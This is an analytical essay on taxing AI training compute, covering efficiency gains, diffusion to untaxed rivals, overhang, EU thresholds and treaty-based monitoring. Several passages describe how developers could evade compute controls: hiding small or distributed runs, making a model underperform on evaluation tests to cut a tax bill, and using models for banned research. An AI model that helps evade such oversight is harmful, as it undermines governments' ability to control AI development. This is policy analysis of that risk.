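*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, so the leading developers also advance. Cheaper chips and better algorithms contribute to both effects. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

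Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous capabilities will appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and then spread. If AI models can help design a biological weapon once they reach a certain level of performance, the developer with the largest budget will reach that level first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the leader will have moved on to capabilities that nobody else has. Before a capability spreads, the leader can warn others and use its stronger model for defense, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Defense may be much harder in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed.

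A tax complicates this picture if some developers don't pay it. Suppose that without a tax, a leader would spend $100 million on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while a rival in another country spends $10 million on 10²⁵ FLOP. The leader then has to pay a 50% tax. Its demand elasticity (ε) is 0.5, and the tax eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient. The rival pays no tax and spends $10 million whatever happens. Their effective compute, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, is then:

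| Case | Leader | Untaxed rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10-fold |
| Tax, no new methods | 8.2 | 1.00 | 8.2-fold |
| Tax, leader keeps the new methods secret | 8.8 | 1.00 | 8.8-fold |
| Tax, new methods reach the rival | 8.8 | 1.15 | 7.6-fold |

Most of the narrowing of the gap comes from the tax itself. Induced efficiency narrows the gap further if the new methods spread, and partly restores it if they don't.

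The rival might also get cheaper chips. If taxed developers buy fewer chips and the price of compute falls by 10%, the rival's $10 million buys 11% more FLOPs. With the new methods as well, its effective compute is 28% higher than it would have been without the tax. Secrecy about methods would not prevent the gain from cheaper chips.

If the leader's effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, its loss from the tax amounts to a delay of less than three weeks. With a fixed budget, the rival's effective compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, threefold from algorithms and 1.49-fold from cheaper hardware, so an extra 15% puts it about five weeks ahead of schedule. Without the tax, the rival would match any given capability about 18 months after the leader reached it. The tax would shorten that gap by about seven weeks. In practice the early effect would be smaller, because the 15% gain would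 take several years to build up.

A small developer that pays the tax is worse off. Its compute costs 50% more and its methods are 15% more efficient, so each unit of effective compute costs it 30% more than before. Induced methods widen access only for developers who don't pay the tax, whether they are abroad, in hiding or below an exemption threshold such as the one in Sammet and Wale's proposal. If every developer paid, fewer could afford a given capability than without the tax, even if every new method spread immediately.

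### Secrecy and publication

How much an untaxed rival gains depends largely on what the leaders publish. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of these details about GPT-4 in 2023. They think methods now spread from the leading companies mainly when employees change jobs, someone leaks them, or another developer finds them independently.

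A tax gives taxed developers another reason to keep their methods secret, because publishing them would help competitors that don't pay the tax. Secrecy makes research less productive, but it also keeps new methods from untaxed developers, which may be a reasonable trade from a safety point of view.

Some developers publish their methods. DeepSeek described in detail how it got more out of restricted chips, so American companies with far more compute could read about those methods. The Muon optimizer went from a public contest to use in training a trillion-parameter model in about a year. New methods could spread within months if the tax prompts research at universities and companies that release open models, but the rest of the world will be slow to benefit if the tax mostly prompts research inside secretive companies.

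Even a published method may help a small developer less than a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency only 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold at 10²⁵. A rival that copied the design for a small run would gain little from it, and would gain more from any methods for small runs that the tax encouraged.

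Spreading the model itself matters far more than spreading methods. If a developer releases its model's parameters, others can use the model without paying for training, and the developer can't take the parameters back. Anyone who steals the parameters also avoids paying for training. An untaxed rival would gain much more from a release or a theft than from a method that saves 15% of its FLOPs.

### Smaller runs are harder to police

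Efficient methods can also help a developer evade the tax or a ban, because a run that needs fewer chips is easier to hide.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He considers an international agreement that bans training runs above a compute threshold and moves all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. Better algorithms weaken this agreement because they make dangerous models possible below the threshold, so governments have to keep lowering it. Eventually, the chips needed to train such a model fit in a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one, he thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible.

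Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The upper figure is MIRI's estimate for developers following the frontier, so it may overstate progress at the frontier itself, but monitors have to worry about followers too. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If chip speed and training time stayed the same, the number needed would fall to 100 in a little over six years at the slow rate and in 20 months at the fast one.

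An extra 15% from a tax would bring that date forward by less than seven weeks at the slow rate and by 12 days at the fast one. The faster algorithms improve on their own, the less the tax matters. If the high estimates are right, there is good reason to worry that compute thresholds will fail, but a tax would contribute little to that failure.

The extra efficiency would be hard to undo. Barnett, who classifies failures by how easily governments could reverse them, considers subverted chip monitoring reversible but algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. He also argues that a government trying to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise list algorithmic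 progress among the core difficulties of checking that countries obey a compute limit, along with distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites. They warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. The two problems reinforce each other, because a run that needs fewer chips is also easier to split among small sites.

### Stored-up capability

If a government holds back large training runs while chips and methods keep improving, developers could make a sudden leap once the restriction ends or someone evades it. People in the field call the unused potential that builds up an overhang. OpenAI used this idea in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* to suggest that developing powerful AI sooner could make the transition more gradual, because less unused compute would have accumulated.

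Nora Belrose, a researcher then at EleutherAI, made the best-known case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay from September 2023. She argued that a moratorium on training more powerful models would:

- make alignment research worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4 or weaker ones;
- raise the chance of a fast takeoff, in which a few AI systems suddenly become much more capable and gain immense power;
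- push research underground and into countries with looser rules.

Her first point is weaker as an argument against a tax, because developers could still train and study frontier models. Her second is the overhang argument, and her third is the problem of the untaxed rival.

The debate revived in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but listed drawbacks that a full system would have to address. Lorica reported Anthropic's worry that laboratories would use the waiting time to find better training methods, which is the same concern as in the overhang argument. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training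 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still thought a simple version of the limit would do some good, though less than other proposals.

How much capability accumulates depends heavily on the kind of restriction. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the figures below are rough upper limits for the two-year restrictions, and assume an ε of 0.5 for the taxes:

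| Restriction removed | Rise in effective compute | Equivalent in normal frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% tax on spending | 1.2-fold | 4 weeks |
| 50-cent charge per 10¹⁸ FLOP, after five years | 2.2-fold | 15 weeks |
| Two-year freeze on the size of training runs | 25-fold | 14 months |
| Two-year freeze on pretraining loss | 225-fold | 2 years |

Under a freeze on run size, developers use better methods as they find them, so only unused chips accumulate. A freeze on loss also stops them from using better methods to improve pretraining, so those methods accumulate too. A tax leaves much less unused than either freeze because developers keep training larger and better models.

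If the tax were repealed, developers could briefly be ahead of where they would have been without it, because they would no longer pay the tax but would still have the extra methods. They would be about nine days ahead after the 50% tax, and about seven weeks ahead after five years of the fixed charge, which could make algorithms 2.2 times as efficient. This lead would fade as research returned to its usual level, because the extra research would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

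The overhang could grow faster now than when Belrose was writing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. A METR employee's comment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), suggests that compute-efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, a freeze on loss would build up a larger overhang than the table shows.

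There are good reasons to expect smaller jumps than these. The 25-fold figure assumes that companies keep buying chips at the usual rate while the largest runs are illegal. Investors would probably fund fewer chips, although chips that serve customers can also train models. Developers would not have tested their new methods at full scale, and some would work less well than expected. There is also little historical precedent for such jumps. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts found no convincing case of another technology stalling and then jumping back to its old trend.

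Until a restriction ends, the best models are also weaker than they would otherwise have been. Opposing the tax because of a later jump in capabilities therefore assumes that a sudden arrival is worse than an earlier one. That could be true, because a gradual increase gives researchers time to study each generation of models and find problems while they are still manageable. But a jump worth four weeks of progress is smaller than the usual gap between major models, so researchers would hardly miss a generation.

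### Anthropic's training delay

As a small example, Anthropic recently postponed the large pretraining run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, while continuing smaller-scale research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as part of a wider effort to slow AI development without stopping it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment.

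Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a 42-day delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about 6% of the training delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly low.

By contrast, restrictions on using new models for research have longer-lasting effects in the same group's modeling. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop better ones. According to Lifland, making that wait permanent would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the project's latest model, that a 14-day wait would delay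 superintelligence by 37 days. It argues that even a 60-day wait is too weak, because developers would keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

If these models are right about what drives progress, a tax that makes final runs smaller but doesn't affect experiments would give little extra time. It would also encourage more efficiency research, which would shorten the delay further. The comparison is inexact, though, because Anthropic delayed only one run, while a tax would affect every run. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved over 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to projects such as alignment. A tax would give it no reason to do that, and might lead it to assign the same people to efficiency research. The two-to-three-day figure also comes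 from a model of AI progress, since nobody can observe when dangerous capabilities would have arrived without the delay.

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By that standard, the seven weeks an untaxed rival might gain on a taxed leader would also be substantial, even though a seven-week change in the overall pace of AI would be minor.

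### What the danger depends on

The tax lowers some risks and raises others, so people who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about whether it makes the world safer. Bengio and colleagues focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. If the most capable model causes most of the danger, the tax helps as long as the leaders pay it. In the example, the leader has 12% less effective compute, even after the induced research. This benefit would disappear if the tax backfired, which happens when r × η exceeds 1, or if an untaxed developer took the lead.

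Most developers that reach a dangerous capability while the tax is in force would have reached it without the tax. Over three years, ordinary progress at the threefold annual rate cuts the compute needed for a given capability 27-fold, and the extra 15% raises that to 31-fold.

The tax looks worse if the danger depends on how many developers can build a harmful model. A terrorist group needs a model that is capable enough for its purpose, and gains little from a better one. Methods induced by the tax then add to the danger if they reach untaxed developers, and the leader's 12% loss does not offset that. But if nearly every developer with enough chips pays the tax, fewer of them can afford the harmful model. In that case, the share of these developers who pay matters more than how much efficiency research the tax prompts.

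In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that capabilities have to advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In a passage that Gould and Bostock quote, he suggests that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 50% tax would delay the leaders by far less than a year. To set them back by a year, a tax would have to reduce their effective compute 15-fold. At an ε of 0.5, the price of effective compute would have to rise 225-fold, after allowing for any induced efficiency.

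Even a short delay may be worthwhile if companies can't arrange one themselves. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research, and noted that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. A domestic tax applies to every company in a country, so none falls behind its domestic rivals by paying it. But the tax doesn't reduce competitive pressure between countries, and an untaxed country that benefits from the induced methods has even less reason to adopt a tax of its own.

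Belrose's fear that a few AI systems could gain immense power suggests another measure, the size of the leader's advantage. People who share that fear might welcome a tax that reduced the advantage from tenfold to 7.6-fold, but anyone counting on the leader to build defenses before others catch up would see the same reduction as harmful.

For some dangerous models, neither the tax nor the efficiency gains it induces would matter much. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialized biological models could help people develop weapons, even if the models take little compute to train. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, such a run costs $100 and the tax adds $50. The tax wouldn't stop anyone who has the necessary data and expertise, and a 15% more efficient method would save them about $20.

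## Tax designs that account for efficiency gains

A government that expects a training tax to prompt efficiency research can allow for it by setting a higher rate. Under the middle estimates of the research response and the returns to research, making effective compute 50% more expensive in the long run takes a tax of 84% to 125%, because efficiency eventually rises by 22% to 50% and offsets the rest of the tax. Ordinary efficiency progress is harder to allow for, since it may cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year.

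### A rate that rises with progress

A charge per FLOP could rise automatically with algorithmic efficiency, as income tax brackets in the United States do with consumer prices. If the charge starts at 50 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP and triples every year, it reaches $4.50 after two years. At the threefold annual rate of progress, a model that used to take 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the tax on it would still be $50 million. The compute itself would cost only about $5 million by then if hardware keeps improving by 49% a year.

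The government still has to count FLOPs, and it also has to forecast algorithmic progress. Estimates of past progress range from 1.6-fold to tenfold a year. After five years, a schedule that assumed threefold progress a year would charge 23 times the intended tax for a given capability if the true rate was 1.6-fold, and about 1/410 of the intended tax if it was tenfold. Officials could correct the schedule each year, but nobody publishes an agreed index of algorithmic efficiency, and developers keep much of the necessary data secret.

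This design rewards the same research as a fixed charge per FLOP, and the reward grows each year if the demand elasticity (ε) is below 1. After two years the tax is ten times the price of the compute. If r × η is 0.5, a tax that large would eventually make algorithms 3.3 times as efficient as they would be without it, so a schedule based on earlier progress would rise too slowly. Correcting the schedule each year would weaken the reward a little. If the government followed the average efficiency of four equally large developers, a higher tax rate would offset about a quarter of each developer's gain.

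A rate that tripled every January would also encourage developers to rush training runs before the increase. The tax on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from $50 million in December to $150 million in January. Raising the rate by about 10% a month instead would avoid that jump.

The effect on small users is a bigger problem. After five years the charge would be $121.50 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a university group that spent $1,400 on a run of 10²² FLOP would owe $1.2 million. A rising rate therefore needs an exemption for small runs.

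### A charge on effective compute

Instead of forecasting progress, the government could tax effective compute directly by multiplying each run's FLOPs by the efficiency of the method. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP by the reference method, then finds a method that needs half as many FLOPs for the same model:

| | Charge per FLOP | Charge on effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and tax, old method | $100 million + $50 million | $100 million + $50 million |
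| Compute and tax, new method | $50 million + $25 million | $50 million + $50 million |
| Saving | $75 million | $50 million |

The saving under the charge on effective compute is the same as it would be with no tax. In practice, the charge makes efficiency research less rewarding than no tax does, because it leads the developer to train a smaller model. If τ is the charge per unit of effective compute and p is the price of a FLOP, the developer maximizes

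V(A × C) − pC − τ × A × C

By the same reasoning as for a tax on FLOPs, a 1% efficiency gain is then worth 1% of pC, the compute bill excluding the tax. If ε is 0.5 and the charge initially raises the price of effective compute by half, the developer buys 18% less compute, so the reward for efficiency also falls by 18%. A charge per FLOP would instead raise that reward by 22%.

One objection to this design is that it taxes developers more for having better methods. If two developers each use 10²⁶ FLOP and one has a method twice as efficient, that developer pays $100 million while the other pays $50 million. Someone who worries only about dangerous capability might accept the higher charge, since the better method produces the more capable model. But the charge would also discourage research that saves electricity and makes harmless models cheaper.

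Measuring efficiency is the main practical difficulty. Officials could train a series of models with the reference method, plot their test scores against the FLOPs used to train them, and estimate how many FLOPs that method would need to match the developer's model. For the largest models, they would have to extrapolate or pay for very large training runs. An error of only 0.1 points on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, where ten times the compute adds 0.39 points, changes the estimate of effective compute 1.8-fold and could turn a $50 million tax bill into $90 million. Developers could also lower their bill by making a model perform badly on the test or by finishing its training afterwards.

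*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, limits training by FLOPs. Scher and colleagues too would prefer to limit it by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. This is less of a problem for a tax than for their ban, because officials can assess a tax after the run, but the developer would have to start training without knowing how much tax it would owe.

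A simpler version would use a published list of multipliers for known methods, such as 2 for a mixture-of-experts design. Developers would then have good reason to invent unlisted methods and keep them secret.

### Allowances meant to encourage efficiency

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for AI computation to promote efficiency, which some other designs try to avoid rewarding. Bornstein and Bedi want to cut emissions and help academics and small companies compete, so they welcome the wider access that worries people concerned about misuse. They cite DeepSeek's response to export controls as evidence that such incentives work.

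Their system covers the use of finished models. They fear that a cap on all FLOPs would harm leading research, so they exempt training. Each large company would get free allowances for electricity, and could sell any it didn't need. In their model, a company that uses x FLOPs has a loss of x^(−k), where k measures how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. If each FLOP costs a and an allowance for it costs b, the company chooses

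x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

It therefore uses fewer FLOPs than it would without the allowances. The formula implies that ε is 1/(k + 1), which is always below 1, so Bornstein and Bedi in effect assume the condition under which a higher price makes efficiency more rewarding. With k = 1 and an allowance price of half the compute cost, use falls by 18%, as it does under a 50% tax with an ε of 0.5. But they hold efficiency constant, so they prove that companies would compute less without addressing whether companies would find better methods.

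The formula for distributing allowances may also weaken the incentive for algorithmic research. A company's allocation is its FLOPs multiplied by a benchmark number of watts per FLOP, so it gains from chips that use less power. If it finds an algorithm that needs fewer FLOPs, it uses fewer allowances now but may get fewer later. For a company at the benchmark, the two effects could nearly cancel. A training tax that gave rebates in proportion to past FLOPs would have the same flaw.

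### Thresholds that go out of date

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it requires the European Commission to amend this threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on a change that September. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although the threshold dated from 2023 and tens of models would soon exceed it. The rules became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026).

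Whether to raise or lower the threshold is also in dispute. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model with the capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10²³ three years later. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year over the same period, a threshold that covers only models near the frontier has to rise to 1.25 × 10²⁷. The two numbers differ by a factor of more than 3,000. A government therefore has to decide whether to tax all models above a fixed level of capability or only the leading ones before it can decide which way to move the threshold.

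Bengio and other experts supported revising the EU threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption. A tax law could similarly exempt a developer that shows its model is harmless, though officials would then have to test capabilities after all.

A threshold also concentrates the reward for efficiency on developers just above it. Suppose the 50-cent charge applies to every FLOP of any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs $11 million, and its developer owes $5.5 million in tax. A method that produces the same model with 10²⁵ FLOP saves $1 million in compute and the entire tax. If the charge applied only to FLOPs above the threshold, the method would save $500,000 in tax, so developers would have much less reason to cut compute to the threshold.

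Lowering the threshold eventually brings in runs that inspectors would struggle to find. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1,170 chips for 100 days. They think governments could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. If the threshold started at 10²⁵ FLOP and fell threefold a year, 100 chips could reach it in a 100-day run after a little over two years.

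### Experiments and safety research

Taxing the compute used for experiments is the easiest way to avoid encouraging efficiency research, because it makes that research more expensive. It also spares officials from deciding which runs count as research.

That decision would be hard. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool," as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If experiments were exempt, a developer could call the first 90% of a training run an experiment and pay tax only on the rest. The law could prevent this by taxing all the compute in a released model's history, including compute used to train any earlier model it started from. But a developer could still use an unreleased model for its own research without paying the tax.

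A government could also exempt only small experiments. The cheap tests behind many past innovations would stay untaxed, but methods whose benefits appear only near frontier scale would cost more to develop.

A tax on all experiments would make safety research more expensive too. To exempt safety research, officials would have to distinguish it from capability research. Gan considers this harder than distinguishing training from use, partly because legitimate safety work can also improve capabilities. The government could instead tax both and spend the revenue on safety. Gan points out that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research.

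Even without an exemption, a higher compute price can make developers safer, according to Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Each one's chance of winning a race equals its share of total performance, and a disaster hurts them all. If a developer spends X_s of compute on safety and X_p on performance, its odds of not causing a disaster are

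s, proportional to X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

α and β measure how much safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When developers are identical, a higher price reduces the probability of disaster if and only if θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction reverses this condition.) For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a tax makes every developer cut its compute for both safety and performance by a third. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 11%, because lower performance reduces the risk more than the lost safety research increases it. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen by 10%.

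Jensen and colleagues' model assumes that the price of compute does not affect efficiency. In the first case, if the tax also led to methods that made performance research 15% more efficient but didn't help safety research, nearly all of the 11% improvement would disappear. If the methods helped both equally, an improvement of about 7% would remain. A tax would therefore do more good if efficient methods were also useful for safety research.

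The model is too simple to predict the effect of a real tax, since compute is its only input and no developer can enter or leave the race. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims by computer for selected values instead of proving them, and nobody has a good estimate of θ. In the model, giving one developer cheaper compute can reduce safety, unless the discount is so large that rivals can hardly compete. A tax that only some developers pay gives the others such a discount.

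### Limits on efficiency research

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would restrict the research itself. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²², rather than tax them, but a tax could include the same restrictions on research. Those restrictions apply to research that would dramatically reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI and to research on better AI chips. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which to monitor. Countries would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Training runs that need approval could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had broken the rules.

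They give three reasons for going this far:

- Ordinary progress keeps shrinking the clusters that inspectors have to monitor.
- Progress can jump without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, about two years of normal progress.
- A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute.

If the limits worked, they would solve most of the problems with the other designs. Tax rates and thresholds would stay accurate for longer, and officials could measure effective compute more easily because developers' methods would change slowly. But if ε is below 1, a charge per FLOP would make breaking the rules with a secret method more profitable. A charge on effective compute would not create this incentive if officials could detect the method.

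The most serious objection to restricting research is that useful work would be lost. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" and concede that their treaty gives up beneficial AI capabilities. They would allow research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, but a better optimizer can help train both diagnostic and general-purpose models. Cheaper training also saves energy and lets universities study models they could not otherwise afford. Losing these benefits is hard to justify just to prevent the extra 10% to 20% of efficiency that a 50% tax might induce. The case for the limits therefore depends on the danger of ordinary progress, which exists with or without a tax.

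Banning only publication would cost less and would keep some methods from untaxed rivals. But leading companies already publish little, so the ban would mostly affect universities and developers of open models. Outsiders would also find it harder to check how companies train their models.

Secrecy has some precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private researcher discovered it. Courts have still not settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. US arms export rules also restricted the spread of cryptography until 1996. Efficient training methods would be harder to contain than bomb designs, because anyone with a few chips can test a training method, as the volunteers behind Muon did.

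Scher and colleagues propose enforcing the limits through interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the power the treaty would give them to track researchers, but think uncontrolled superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

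Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a country may not let foreign inspectors into its classified programs. Other countries could not then confirm that it was complying, even if it was. A secret program would still struggle to recruit leading researchers without anyone noticing, because there are so few of them.

Even a complete stop to algorithmic research would not make an agreement permanent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development while their stocks of chips grow. More chips let a country that cheats reach the frontier sooner, which leaves its rival less time to respond. In one example, the countries no longer have enough reason to cooperate after 18.9 months.

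Barnett warns that rules limiting what human researchers can work on will be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. Inspectors would then have to monitor how companies use their finished models, because a company could use them to develop a banned training method without human researchers.
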